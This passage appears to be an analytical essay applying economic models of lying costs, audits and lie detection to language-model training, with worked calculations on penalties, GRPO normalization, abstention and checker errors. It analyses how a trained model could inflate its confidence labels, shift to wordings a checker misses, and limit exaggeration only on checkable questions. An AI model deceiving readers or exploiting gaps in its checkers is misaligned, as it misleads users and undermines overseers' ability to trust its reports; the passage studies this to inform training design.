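In an experiment that allowed vague messages, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) found that participants kept their messages consistent with the truth but used the imprecision to their own benefit. More of them were vague when they had reason to worry about appearing dishonest. In the working paper *Deceptive Communication*, senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. Both results support the assumption that a true but misleading statement costs people less than a false one, though neither shows that it costs nothing.

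### Evidence that is cheap to fake

In Kartik's model with a large bias, a very small lying cost has almost no effect. It can have a large effect when cheap talk is informative but fragile. Barton (2022) gives an example in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*. A salesperson knows which of two products, A and B, is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The salesperson earns 1 for selling B, 0.5 for selling A and nothing if the customer walks away. The customer buys a product only if at least 75% sure that it is good.

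The cheap-talk game has an informative equilibrium even though the salesperson cares only about the commission. When B is good, the salesperson always recommends B. When A is good, the salesperson recommends A two thirds of the time and B otherwise. A customer who hears "A" is certain that A is good and buys it. A customer who hears "B" is 75% sure that B is good, which leaves them indifferent, and buys half the time. Both recommendations earn the salesperson 0.5 on average, so the salesperson is willing to follow this strategy.

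The salesperson has no reason to prefer the informative pattern. Suppose salespeople differ slightly, in ways the customer can't see, in how much they value a sale of A. Then almost every one of them strictly prefers one recommendation, and prefers the same one whichever product is good, so the recommendation no longer depends on the truth. Barton, adapting a result by Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics, proves that such uncertainty about the sender's tastes, however slight, rules out persuasion when those tastes don't depend on the facts.

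Barton's remedy is weakly verified disclosure. The sender presents evidence that rules out certain possibilities, but can fabricate it at a small cost, as when checks rarely catch a lie. In the example, suppose the salesperson can either show evidence against B or show nothing. Private tastes shift the value of selling A by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all shifts equally likely, and fabricating the evidence costs 0.03.

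1. When A is good, the evidence is genuine. If the customer buys B 49.7% of the time after seeing no evidence, two thirds of salespeople prefer to show it.
2. When B is good, the evidence would be false. Showing it would earn at most 0.51 - 0.03 = 0.48, so every salesperson shows nothing.
3. A customer who sees the evidence is sure of A, and one who sees none is 75% sure of B, as in the original equilibrium.

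Without the fabrication cost, two thirds of salespeople would show the evidence in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. The cost can be small compared with the commission, as long as it outweighs the differences in taste. No salesperson incurs it in this equilibrium, because all the evidence they show is genuine.

Vagueness is useful here. Barton proves that weakly verified disclosure stabilises every informative equilibrium of this kind whose pattern of messages forms a tree, meaning that if lines link each state of the world to the messages used in it, exactly one path connects any two points. In such an equilibrium, each message leaves a different set of states possible, so the sender can convey each message with its own true statement. A plain aversion to lying, with precise messages only, is less effective. With more than two states, it stabilises only equilibria in which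 just one message is ever a lie or the sender lies in just one state, because the incentive for one intended lie tends to make senders in other states want to tell it too.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) has a related result about messages meant to reassure the other side. Every type of sender wants more cooperation, so free messages convey no information. If messages carry a cost that differs between types, however small, they become partly informative.

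These results don't solve the problem in the running case, where the bias is strong and the penalty is weak. Barton's result preserves information that cheap talk could already convey. It applies to a finite number of states and a sender whose motives barely depend on the state. The salesperson can be indifferent between the two recommendations only because the customer, when exactly 75% sure, is willing to buy B some of the time. But a reader who chooses a weight between 0 and 1 has a single best response to each belief, and a model that always wants a higher weight will never be indifferent between two reports that lead to different weights.

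## When a penalty on caught falsehoods works as a lying cost

Kartik notes that a fixed chance of detection, combined with penalties that rise ever more steeply with the size of the misreport, produces a lying cost of the kind he assumes. Suppose a trainer has a record of each answer's true support t, and a checker flags a false label r with probability p. The trainer then subtracts F(r - t)² from the reward. On average a false label costs the model pF(r - t)², which is a quadratic lying cost of intensity

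k = pF.

With p = 0.2 and F = 5, k is 1. If b is 1/4, the model should behave as in the earlier worked case.

This translation relies on five conditions. The penalty must grow with the lie, detection must not depend on a wording that the model can choose, the model must know the truth, the pressure must still act after training ends, and the reader must adjust to the inflation. Any of them can fail in practice, and each failure changes the prediction in its own way. (The worked examples below are calculations for illustration, not published results.)

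### Audits and the size of the fine

Economists have studied random checks backed by fines mostly in connection with taxes. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer who decides how much income to hide. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares this decision to choosing between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is safe because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income escapes tax unless it is discovered, in which case it is charged at a penalty rate above the ordinary tax rate. Hiding at least a little pays whenever the tax rate exceeds the penalty rate times the probability of discovery. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, any probability below one half is too low to deter evasion.

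Realistic estimates put the frequency of audits well below one in ten, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone evades. Sandmo gives several reasons to doubt this. Taxpayers may overestimate the probability of discovery. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who hides wages is almost certain to be found out. Evasion may also give people a bad conscience, whether or not they are audited.

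A trainer can't count on the first of these. Training adjusts the model in response to penalties the trainer actually applies, so a checker that rarely catches a falsehood has little effect unless F is large.

The obvious remedy is to make F large. The economist Matthew Rablen describes the tax model as little more than an application of Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of law enforcement, which weighs the size of the fine against the probability of detection. In the formula k = pF, an increase in either can fully offset a decrease in the other. A checker that catches 1% of false labels should work as well with F = 100 as one that catches 20% does with F = 5.

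However, this equivalence holds only on average, and training works from samples. Many trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others. If all eight answers in a group carry false labels, a checker with p = 0.2 misses all of them 17% of the time. A checker with p = 0.01 misses all of them 92% of the time, so most such groups contain no penalty for false labels.

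GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains only two different rewards, the normalized scores depend on how many answers received each reward and not on how far apart the rewards are. If the checker flags one of eight otherwise equal answers, the flagged answer gets a score of about -2.65 whether the penalty F is 5 or 500. A larger penalty then cannot make up for rare detection, and k no longer equals pF.

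He and colleagues trained models to answer or abstain under penalties of varying size, and found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards. The models learned to respond to the size of the penalty when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but the response nearly disappeared when they restored the division. The problem should be milder in the running case, where the reward also varies with how impressed the scorer is. Even there, one very large penalty inflates its group's standard deviation, so the flagged answer's score can't fall much below -2.65 in a group of eight.

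### Penalties that grow with the lie

The fine in Allingham and Sandmo's model is proportional to the hidden income. For a taxpayer who cares only about average income, every hidden dollar then brings the same expected gain or loss, so the best choice is to hide everything or nothing. Partial evasion occurs in the model only because the taxpayer dislikes risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a trainer who wants restraint has to build it into the penalty, which is why it matters that Kartik's lying cost is convex, rising faster as the lie grows.

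Unlike a quadratic penalty, though, a proportional one can deter even the smallest lies, because it applies at its full rate from the first step above the truth. In the quadratic example, that step gains the sender 2b per unit of inflation, so honest labels are an equilibrium if the proportional penalty averages at least 2b per unit. With b = 1/4, an average rate of 0.5 is enough.

Many training penalties are likely to be flat, because a checker that only returns "true" or "false" doesn't measure how false a statement is. A model that gives a false label then incurs no further penalty for making it more false. Flat penalties lack what criminologists and economists call marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages an offender from committing a worse offence. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested for it in the sentences of a representative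 sample of US inmates, using differences between states over 50 years. Steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes. This supports the idea that grading penalties changes which offences people choose, but the association may not be causal, and a sample of inmates can't show how many people the sanctions deterred altogether.

To see how a flat penalty affects the reports, suppose support is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the model's reward equals the reader's action a, and any false label carries an expected penalty c between 0 and 1 (not the cutoff c of the earlier sections). In one equilibrium, only the models with the weakest support lie. Let L be the share that lies and m the lowest false label.

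1. Labels between L and m come only from honest models, so the reader believes them.
2. Liars pay the same penalty for any label, so every label they use must lead to the same action. That action is m. If it were lower, a liar would do better with a label just under m, which the reader believes. It can't be higher, because nobody who sends the label m has support above m.
3. A model with support L must be indifferent between telling the truth, which earns L, and lying, which earns m - c. So m = L + c.
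4. The reader must be right on average about all labels from m upwards. Those labels come from honest models with support between m and 1 and from liars with support between 0 and L. Setting their average support equal to m gives (1 - m)² = 2mL - L².

Solving the last two equations gives

L = (1 - c)²/2 and m = (1 + c²)/2.

At c = 0.5, one model in eight lies, giving a label of at least 0.625. A small lie isn't worthwhile, since raising a label from 0.5 to 0.55 would gain 0.05 and lose 0.5. The average lie is large, from a true support of about 0.06 to a label of about 0.88. Under a quadratic lying cost, nearly every model lies, but most lies are small.

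| Expected penalty c | Share that lies | Lowest false label | Share of false labels from there up | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 0.51 | 45% | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 28% | 0.53 | 37.5% | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.63 | 25% | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 0.78 | 12.5% | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.91 | 5% | 0.004 |

The reader's error falls much more slowly than the number of lies. At c = 0.5, seven models in eight are honest, yet the error is still about 69% of what it would be if the reader ignored the labels. Most of that error comes from the lies, but some comes from honest models with strong support, because the reader can't separate them from the liars and acts on 0.625 whether the label is 0.7 or 1. A trainer who counted only lies would therefore overestimate how much the penalty had helped the reader. Once c reaches 1, no model gains by lying, and the flat penalty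 becomes the prohibitive K in Sobel's version of the disclosure game.

A flat penalty can still lead to graded exaggeration if larger lies are easier to catch. Suppose the checker flags a label inflated by d with probability 0.8d², which is under 1% for an inflation of 0.1 and 20% for 0.5. With a flat penalty of 1.25, the expected penalty is d², the same as a quadratic penalty with k = 1. The expected penalty also rises with d² if the detection probability and the penalty each rise in proportion to d. Because the incentive to exaggerate depends on how the expected penalty changes with the size of the lie, a trainer needs to measure how detection varies with size. A single detection rate averaged over lies of all sizes doesn't show this.

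That measurement could also reveal a tolerance. If the checker passes any label within 0.1 of the record, an inflation of 0.1 carries no penalty. A model with a bias above 0.1 will then inflate its labels by at least 0.1 if the scorer believes them, however heavy the penalty for larger lies.

### Honest labels that the checker flags

A checker also makes mistakes in the other direction. If it flags a share f of honest labels, an honest model loses fF on average and a lying one loses pF. Only the difference gives the model a reason to be honest, so the deterrent of a flat penalty is

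(p - f)F.

With F = 1, a checker that flags 80% of lies and 30% of honest labels creates an effective penalty on lying of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. In the flat-penalty example, 12.5% of models would then lie, whereas the detection rate alone would predict 2%. If the checker flags honest and false labels equally often, no value of F deters lying.

When p is above f, a larger F can restore the deterrent, but it also raises the average loss from an honest label. If silence carries no penalty, models with weak support may then do better by staying silent.

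A graded penalty is less sensitive to random error. Suppose the checker misreads the true support by an amount that averages zero and doesn't depend on the label, and the trainer bases the penalty on the squared distance between the label and this reading. The expected penalty is then the usual quadratic term plus a constant that is the same for honest and inflated labels. The error raises the expected penalty for making any claim but doesn't change how far the model inflates. This no longer holds if the checker is biased. If it reads support 0.1 too low on average, the label with the lowest expected penalty is 0.1 below the true support.

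### Wordings that the checker misses

In Kartik's model, the lying cost doesn't depend on how the sender words a claim. An audit penalty has this property only if the checker is equally likely to catch a falsehood however it is worded.

Suppose the checker flags 20% of false claims worded as "the evidence strongly supports this" and 5% of those worded as "specialists regard this as settled", and the scorer gives both wordings the same score. With F = 5, the first wording has a k of 1 and the second has a k of 0.25. Training favours the wording that earns the same reward with fewer penalties, so the lower k applies. With b = 1/4, this drop in k raises the share of answers that claim full support from 34% to 72%. Claims in any wording that the checker never flags but the scorer still rewards are cheap talk.

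A detection rate measured before training can therefore be badly misleading. If the model at first uses the plain wording nine times in ten, the checker catches 18.5% of its false claims, and k appears to be about 0.93. As the model shifts to the other wording, k falls to 0.25, although neither the checker nor the penalty has changed. A trainer would have to measure p again on the trained model's claims, using a more reliable method to find the lies that the checker missed.

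Sandmo notes that taxpayers have more opportunities to hide capital income than wages. Similarly, in the running case, a false claim that a cited document exists is harder to hide than a dishonest judgement about the weight of the evidence.

People seem to seek out such gaps even without an auditor. In *Deceptive Communication*, senders preferred evasion to direct lies, partly because they did not want others to see them as deceptive, and receivers responded strongly to the language used to deceive them. Reward alone can train a language model to favor evasion over direct lies, even without that motive.

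A reader who knows which wordings the checker misses can limit the damage by giving less credit to claims phrased that way. A model with strong support for its claim then has a reason to use the plain wording, because a model with weak support would risk more by copying it. This works much as Grossman's warranties do, except that a false claim is risky rather than impossible. The reader's scepticism doesn't help if the scorer used in training doesn't account for the gap, because the model learns its wording from that scorer.

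### Mistakes and lies

The sender in Kartik's model knows t, but a language model often doesn't know whether its answer is right, so a penalty on false statements punishes mistakes as well as lies.

With a quadratic penalty, a model that has only an estimate of the support faces an expected penalty of k times the squared distance between the label and that estimate, plus k times the variance of the estimation error. The second term is the same for every label, so the model inflates relative to its best estimate just as it would relative to the truth. A flat penalty doesn't separate ignorance from inflation in this way. The model loses the same amount, F, for an honest mistake as for a deliberate lie, and a trainer who looks only at the flag can't tell which one occurred.

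The way to deal with honest mistakes is to let the model decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earned the same score as an error. Under such a rule, a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining.

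They propose telling the model a confidence threshold T and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and -T/(1-T) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability x of being right then earns on average

x - (1 - x)T/(1 - T) = (x - T)/(1 - T),

which is positive only when x is above T. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At T = 0.75, a model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

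This rule discourages guessing, whether or not the model has a motive to deceive. Now suppose the model knows that an answer is false, but the answer would please the scorer enough to earn an extra reward B. The model still does better to give the answer if B exceeds the penalty, T/(1-T), so at T = 0.75 the rule deters knowing lies that would earn less than 3 extra points. The penalty therefore determines both how unsure the model can be and still answer, and how much extra reward makes a lie worth telling. A trainer who chooses T only with uncertainty in mind may leave high-reward lies undeterred.

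The rule also assumes that the checker catches every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders may occasionally score a wrong bluff as correct. If the checker catches a share p of wrong answers and marks the rest as right, an answer with probability x of being right scores 1 - (1-x)p(1+F) on average, where F is the penalty for a wrong answer. With F = 3, catching half of the wrong answers lowers the threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.5. If the checker catches only a quarter, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. With a checker that catches half, keeping the threshold at 0.75 requires a penalty of 7.

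Even with a perfect checker, the model must be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. He and colleagues trained on this rule (later rescaling the rewards without changing the threshold), and their models did badly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. For targets between 0 and 0.9, the smaller model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.39 for a model trained without penalties. Training with penalties made the model abstain on more questions, but the answers it still gave were nearly as unreliable as before. He and colleagues attribute errors on such tests largely to missing knowledge. A heavier penalty wouldn't help the model identify which of its answers are wrong.

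An ignorant sender isn't always worse for the receiver than an informed, biased one. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) models a speaker who neither knows nor cares about the truth as an uninformed sender in a cheap-talk game, and shows that in some circumstances the receiver does better when it doesn't know whether the sender is informed. The sender in this model faces no penalty, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat ignorance as just a worse form of lying.

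### After training ends

A released model typically faces no further penalty F, unlike a taxpayer, who may be audited again next year. The model's weights are fixed, so any restraint it shows comes from habits the penalty produced during training. In Sandmo's terms, training has to instill something that acts like a conscience, which imposes a lying cost with or without an auditor.

If questions after release resemble those in training, the habit should produce the same labels as the penalty did. The obvious difference is that the trainer can only check answers for which there is a record, while users ask many questions for which there is none, because they rarely need to ask about something already on record. Suppose half of the training questions have a record, and the model can tell which half. Its reward is then highest if it inflates by a limited amount on those questions and as far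 as its bias suggests on the others. The penalty has therefore taught it to limit inflation only where its answers can be checked.

A model that can't tell checkable questions from uncheckable ones, or whose training pushes it towards one rule for both, will carry some restraint over to the uncheckable ones. If it can't tell them apart, and half the training questions have a record on which the checker has p = 0.2, the average detection rate over all training questions is 0.1. The lying cost is then half what the trainer would calculate from the recorded questions alone, but it applies to every question. The effect of the penalty therefore depends heavily on how well the model can recognise a checkable question, which the theory can't predict.

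Some evidence suggests that a learned response to penalties carries over to new material. He and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and on questions that require combining facts, then tested on eight benchmarks, including types of science questions absent from the training set. The smaller model's average rate of abstention rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. On competition mathematics, it also responded sensibly to targets up to 0.95, beyond the highest it had seen in training. But the model gained nothing from being wrong. It is harder to say whether restraint against profitable lies would last in the same way, because it would have to hold against an incentive that training also rewarded.

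Later training can also remove the restraint. If a developer trains a model with the penalty and then adds a stage that rewards it only for impressing readers, k is zero in that stage. Nothing in the new stage maintains the earlier restraint, and the reward favours inflating the labels again.

### A scorer who believes the label

The bound of b/k assumes a reader who discounts the label, which the scorer in training may not do. If the scorer takes the label at face value, then a = r, and a model that inflates by v receives

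-(v - b)² - kv².

Inflating a little further gains 2(b - v) per unit and costs 2kv. The two are equal at

v = b/(1 + k).

With no penalty, the model inflates by b, the same amount that Kartik and colleagues' formula gives when all readers are credulous. The bound under a discounting reader is higher at every k.

| k, with b = 1/4 | Inflation if the scorer believes the label | Bound if the reader discounts |
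|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The difference arises because a believing scorer's action rises with the label. A model that has inflated the label by v is already that much closer to the action it prefers, so it gains less from inflating further. A discounting reader still acts on the truth, so the full incentive b remains however much the model inflates. The difference shrinks as k grows, because the penalty then stops the model before it has moved a believing scorer very far.

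The two cases also differ in how inflation varies with support. With a believing scorer, every model inflates by the same amount, including the one with no support, until the labels reach 1. With a discounting reader, the lowest type is honest and inflation rises towards its bound as support increases. Measuring inflation separately at each level of support could therefore tell the two cases apart even if the average inflation were similar. If the reward equals a, this pattern is the only difference left among separating types, because the inflation under a believing scorer and the bound under a discounting reader are then both 1/(2k).

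Training with a scorer who believes the label can help a sceptical reader after release. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, the trained model adds 0.125 to each label, up to the maximum of 1, so only the top eighth of answers share the label 1. A reader who knows this can subtract 0.125 from any lower label to recover the true value. The average squared error is about 0.00016, a twentieth of the error in the equilibrium with a discounting reader. The error is this small because the model can't respond to the reader's discount. A credulous reader overrates most answers by 0.125.

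If the developer later retrains the model on the reactions of readers who discount its labels, this advantage wears off. With b = 0.25 and k = 1, when readers subtract 0.125, the best inflation is (0.25 + 0.125)/2, or about 0.19. Once readers subtract that, it rises to about 0.22, and each round closes half the remaining gap to 0.25. In general, the best response to a discount of d is to inflate by (b + d)/(1 + k). For any positive k, repeated adjustment raises the inflation from b/(1 + k) toward b/k, as long as the labels have room to rise. The label that users see therefore depends on both the penalty and how many times the model and its readers have adapted to each other.

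Some scorers may also believe the labels while others discount them. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study a receiver who may naively believe the message. They find an equilibrium with inflated language and biased actions, in which the sender still conveys more precise information than it would to a fully strategic receiver. Kartik shows that a probability q of facing a credulous receiver works like a lying cost with k = q/(1-q), so even odds correspond to k = 1. This cost is lowest at the claim that would lead a credulous receiver to the sender's preferred action, which is t + b in the quadratic example. If a trainer added an audit penalty to such a mix of scorers, the penalty would push the label towards the truth, while the cost created by the credulous scorers would push it towards an exaggeration of b.

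## When the listener also learns that a lie was caught

The trainer applies the penalties considered so far directly to the model, and the reader never sees them. A checker can instead put a warning next to a false label, as social media platforms have done with false posts. The warning lowers the model's reward only if the reader gives the answer less weight. Showing a rater the checker's verdict before they score the answer during training has the same effect.

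The trainer sets the size of a fine. If the reader is instead warned of a lie, the penalty is the difference between the action that follows an unflagged lie and the action that follows a flagged one, which depends on what the reader infers about who lies. The equilibrium thus determines the lying cost, which Kartik imposes from outside the game. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, suggests this reading of his lie-detection model and contrasts it with tax reporting, where detection brings a fine or prison.

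Unless noted otherwise, the checker in this section flags a share p of false claims and no honest ones, and the listener learns from a warning only that the claim is false, not what the truth is. The worked numbers are calculated from the published models or simple variants of them.

### Honesty with a small chance of detection

Balbuzanov adds such a checker to the cheap-talk game, in which the sender wants the action t + b. His main result is that every type can report the truth even when the checker misses most lies.

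Suppose that all models are honest and readers believe them. Each model then loses b², because the action is b lower than it wants. A model that falsely claims m gets the action m if the lie passes and some other action y if the reader sees a warning. This gamble suits best the model whose preferred action is the average of the two outcomes, and even that model loses p(1-p)(y-m)². Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if

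p(1-p)(y-m)² ≥ b²

for every claim m. The reader's response to a warning has to be far from the claim.

Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so a warning is unexpected and the reader may attribute it to any type that would make the claim false. In Balbuzanov's construction, the reader acts on 1 after a caught claim below 1/2 and on 0 after a caught claim of 1/2 or more. The distance y-m is then at least 1/2, and honesty holds whenever p(1-p) is at least 4b². Moving the switch from 1/2 down to 2b extends the range at the upper end. The full range, for b up to 1/4, runs from

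p = 1/2 - √(1-16b²)/2 to p = 1/2 + √(1-4b²/(1-2b)²)/2.

| Bias b | Lowest p for full honesty | Highest p below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 98.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |

At b = 0.1, a checker that catches one lie in twenty is enough to support perfectly informative reports, with no inflation and no fine. The result depends heavily on how the reader responds to a caught lie. Acting on 1 after catching a false claim of weak support seems odd, but Balbuzanov gives the example of a lawyer who may call a witness to the stand after catching them pretending to know little about a crime, and may drop a witness caught pretending to know a lot.

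The failure at very high p is more surprising. Take b = 0.1 and p = 0.99, and consider a false claim of 0.1.

- If the reader acts on 0 after the warning, a model with support 0 has nothing to lose. When the checker catches it, the reader treats it as it would have treated an honest report, and when the lie passes, it gets exactly the action it wants.
- If the reader acts on 1 after the warning, a model with support 0.9 makes the claim in the hope that the checker will catch it. It wants the action 1 and gets it 99% of the time. Its average loss is 0.0081, compared with 0.01 for honesty.
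- Any response between 0.1 and 1 suits some other model in the same way.

When p is exactly 1, the worst model cannot lie undetected, so acting on 0 after every warning deters all lies. The reader loses little from the gap just below 1, because Balbuzanov also finds equilibria in which only the lowest types pool, and this pool shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1.

Vague claims close the gap. A model with support 0.1 can claim "between 0.1 and 0.95", which the reader interprets as 0.1. A model with support 0.9 can't be caught in a lie if it makes this claim, because the claim is true for that model. Full honesty is then possible at every p above the same lower limit.

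When p is below 1, cheap-talk equilibria still exist alongside the honest one, so detection makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If b is above 1/4, as it is for a language model rewarded only for impressing its readers, no checker with p below 1 can support full honesty through warnings alone.

### The weakest cases make the strongest claims

*Communication with Detectable Deceit*, a 2018 working paper by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, studies a sender who wants the listener to take the highest possible action whatever the truth. Its main result, as Sadakane and Tam describe it in *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (2022), is that under certain restrictions on beliefs there is a unique equilibrium in which the lowest types lie and all others tell the truth. The liars imitate the highest types, so the listener fully believes intermediate claims and discounts only the highest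 ones.

This resembles the equilibrium under a flat penalty, except that the reader's reaction replaces the fine. Suppose again that support is evenly spread and the model's reward equals a. Let L be the share that lies and m the lowest false label.

1. A reader who sees a warning knows that the model's support is between 0 and L, and acts on L/2.
2. A model with support L must be indifferent between honesty and lying, so L = (1-p)m + pL/2.
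3. As under the flat penalty, the labels that the reader believes only on average, here the unflagged ones from m upwards, must have an average support of m.

These conditions give L = 2(1-p)/(4-3p) and m = 1-L.

| Detection rate p | Share that lies | Lowest false label | Average cost of a lie | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
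| 0.8 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.004 |

A checker that catches a fifth of lies deters almost nobody, lowering L only to 47% from the 50% it would be without a checker. The warning is a mild punishment here because readers already distrust the top labels, so even a liar who isn't caught gains little. At every p in the table, half of the labels at or above m are false before the checker flags any.

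At p = 0.8, the expected penalty for a lie is 0.5, the same as under the flat penalty that readers don't see. Only 12.5% of models lied under the flat penalty, and twice as many lied with the warning. This is because the warning also removes most false labels from the reader's view, which makes the remaining top labels more credible and gives models more reason to imitate them. Readers are still better off with the warning, with an error of 0.026 instead of 0.057. A trainer who compared the two methods by counting lies would therefore choose the one that informs readers less.

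Sadakane and Tam contrast these lies with the inflation in Kartik's model, most of which a reader can undo. In their model, the reader can't tell a liar from an honest sender unless the checker catches the lie.

### A sender who chooses its lying rate in advance

The sender may even lie more as p rises, because a checker makes unflagged claims more credible. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a sender who commits to a reporting strategy before learning the truth. The receiver knows the strategy and responds to it.

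Suppose that 30% of answers are well supported, and that a reader uses an answer only if it is at least 50% likely to be well supported. The model gains 1 whenever the reader uses its answer. Without a checker, the model's best strategy is to report strong support for every well-supported answer and for 43% of the others. False claims then make up 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 30% of all answers, the same share as true claims, so the reader is exactly 50% sure of each claim and uses 60% of the answers.

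Now let the checker catch 30% of lies. If the model didn't change its strategy, an unflagged claim would be more than 50% likely to be true, leaving room for more lies. The model raises its lying rate on bad answers to 61%. After the warnings, false claims again make up 0.7 × 0.61 × 0.7 = 30% of answers, and the reader still uses 60% of them. In general, the lying rate is

3/(7(1-p)),

which reaches 100% at p = 4/7. Up to that point, the checker changes neither party's payoff. The reader makes the right choice 70% of the time, which is no better than rejecting every answer.

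A sender that commits to a lying rate in advance can keep it at the highest level at which readers still trust its claims. Without commitment, a sender that saw a bad answer would always claim it was good, since an honest report earns nothing. If there were also no checker, readers would then ignore the claims. A trained model's fixed weights look like commitment, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't choose them the way the theory requires. It rewards each answer according to the scorer's current reaction, without accounting for how readers would respond once they knew the model's overall lying rate. The commitment case better describes a developer who tests several finished models on readers who know each one's record, then releases the most persuasive.

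Above p = 4/7, the model can't lie more often about bad answers, and better detection starts to help the reader. At p = 0.8, the model's optimal strategy is to claim strong support for 95% of bad answers and falsely report weak support for 56% of good ones. Understating a good answer is safe because a warning would reveal that the answer is good. Without a warning, the reader still uses the answer, because enough of the unflagged reports of weak support are about good answers. The reader uses 47% of answers under this strategy, compared with 44% if the model always claimed strong support, and chooses correctly 83% of the time.

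Min and Ederer also consider a commitment that holds only with some probability and leaves the sender free to choose otherwise. When p is below 4/7, the main result survives if that probability is at least the share of bad answers that the optimal strategy reports honestly. This share is 57% at p = 0 and 39% at p = 0.3. With weaker commitment, better detection can hurt the reader. For example, if the commitment holds 30% of the time and p is below about 0.39, claims of strong support are too unreliable to persuade anyone. The model therefore understates every good answer and relies on the checker to expose the lie, and the reader makes the right choice up to 82% of the time. Just above 0.39, claims of strong support can persuade the reader again, and the reader is right only 70% of the time.

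Min and Ederer show that if a committed sender can make a vague statement such as "the support may be strong or weak", which is never false, it can persuade the receiver as often as if no checker existed. With three or more possible states, it can do this with precise messages alone, at any detection rate. Vague claims helped the receiver in Balbuzanov's model because the two parties' interests partly coincided and each range conveyed an exact value. A committed sender instead uses vague claims to keep the receiver just willing to act.

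### Detectors that also flag honest claims

The effect of detection on lying can also reverse when the detector makes mistakes in both directions. Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, model a sender of high or low type and a detector that gives a noisy signal of whether the message is true. When the detector catches few lies, improving it makes the low type lie more, because a message that passes becomes more persuasive. When it already catches many, improving it further makes the low type lie less. They call the first the persuasive effect and the second the dissuasive effect.

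False alarms also change which detector is best. Yang and colleagues find that, for any given share of lies caught, the designer should make false alarms as rare as possible. But catching more lies usually means flagging more honest messages, so the designer settles for an intermediate detection rate. With a better classifier, the optimal detector may flag a smaller share of the disinformation. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), however, presents an earlier model in which aggressive detectors lead to more truthful messages than conservative ones in part of its range. A designer who wants readers to make good decisions may therefore choose a different threshold from one who only wants fewer lies.

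In the commitment model, rare false alarms hurt the sender without helping the receiver. If the checker flags a small share f of honest claims and p is below 4/7, the reader in the example uses 60% × (1-f) of answers, or 57% when f = 0.05, and gets the same payoff as without false alarms.

### When checking costs the receiver something

So far, checking has cost the receiver nothing and has worked at the same rate for every claim. In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver decides after each claim whether to pay a cost c to learn if it is true, and can't promise in advance to check. Complete honesty is then impossible to sustain, because if the sender never lied, the receiver would have no reason to pay for checks, and without checks a sender who always wants a higher action would lie.

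The value of checking a claim is w(1-w)d², where w is the share of liars among those making it and d is the distance between the average liar and the average truth-teller. The receiver is willing to check at random only if this value equals c. Sadakane and Tam show that when types are evenly spread, the best equilibrium for the receiver divides the types into three intervals. High types state their type exactly, low types each imitate one of the high types, and types in between all make the same vague claim, which the receiver never checks.

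If c is 0.01, in the same units as the reader's squared error, the middle interval has length 2√c = 0.2.

| True support | Report | Does the reader check? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | a false, exact label above 0.25 | sometimes |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | "between 0.05 and 0.25" | never |
| 0.25 to 1 | the true label | sometimes |

The middle types are so similar that checking them isn't worth 0.01. They don't claim more because a listener who caught them lying would mistake them for one of the lowest types. The low types have less to lose, so they are indifferent between the vague claim and the risky lie.

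The reader's average loss is about 0.0087, including the cost of the checks, compared with 0.083 when reports are uninformative. All of this improvement comes from the middle types' restraint, since the value of the information from exposed lies only just covers the cost of the checks.

If a check reveals the true support, rather than only whether the claim is false, an exposed liar is treated no worse than if it had been honest. Everyone then exaggerates, and the reader has to check every answer, at a loss of 0.01. The less informative check is better for the reader because a liar who is caught can't count on being treated as if it had been honest, and the reader assumes the worst about it. For a warning meant to deter lies, this favours "this label is false" over a correction, provided that readers do assume the worst, as the theory supposes.

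### Adding a fine to the warning

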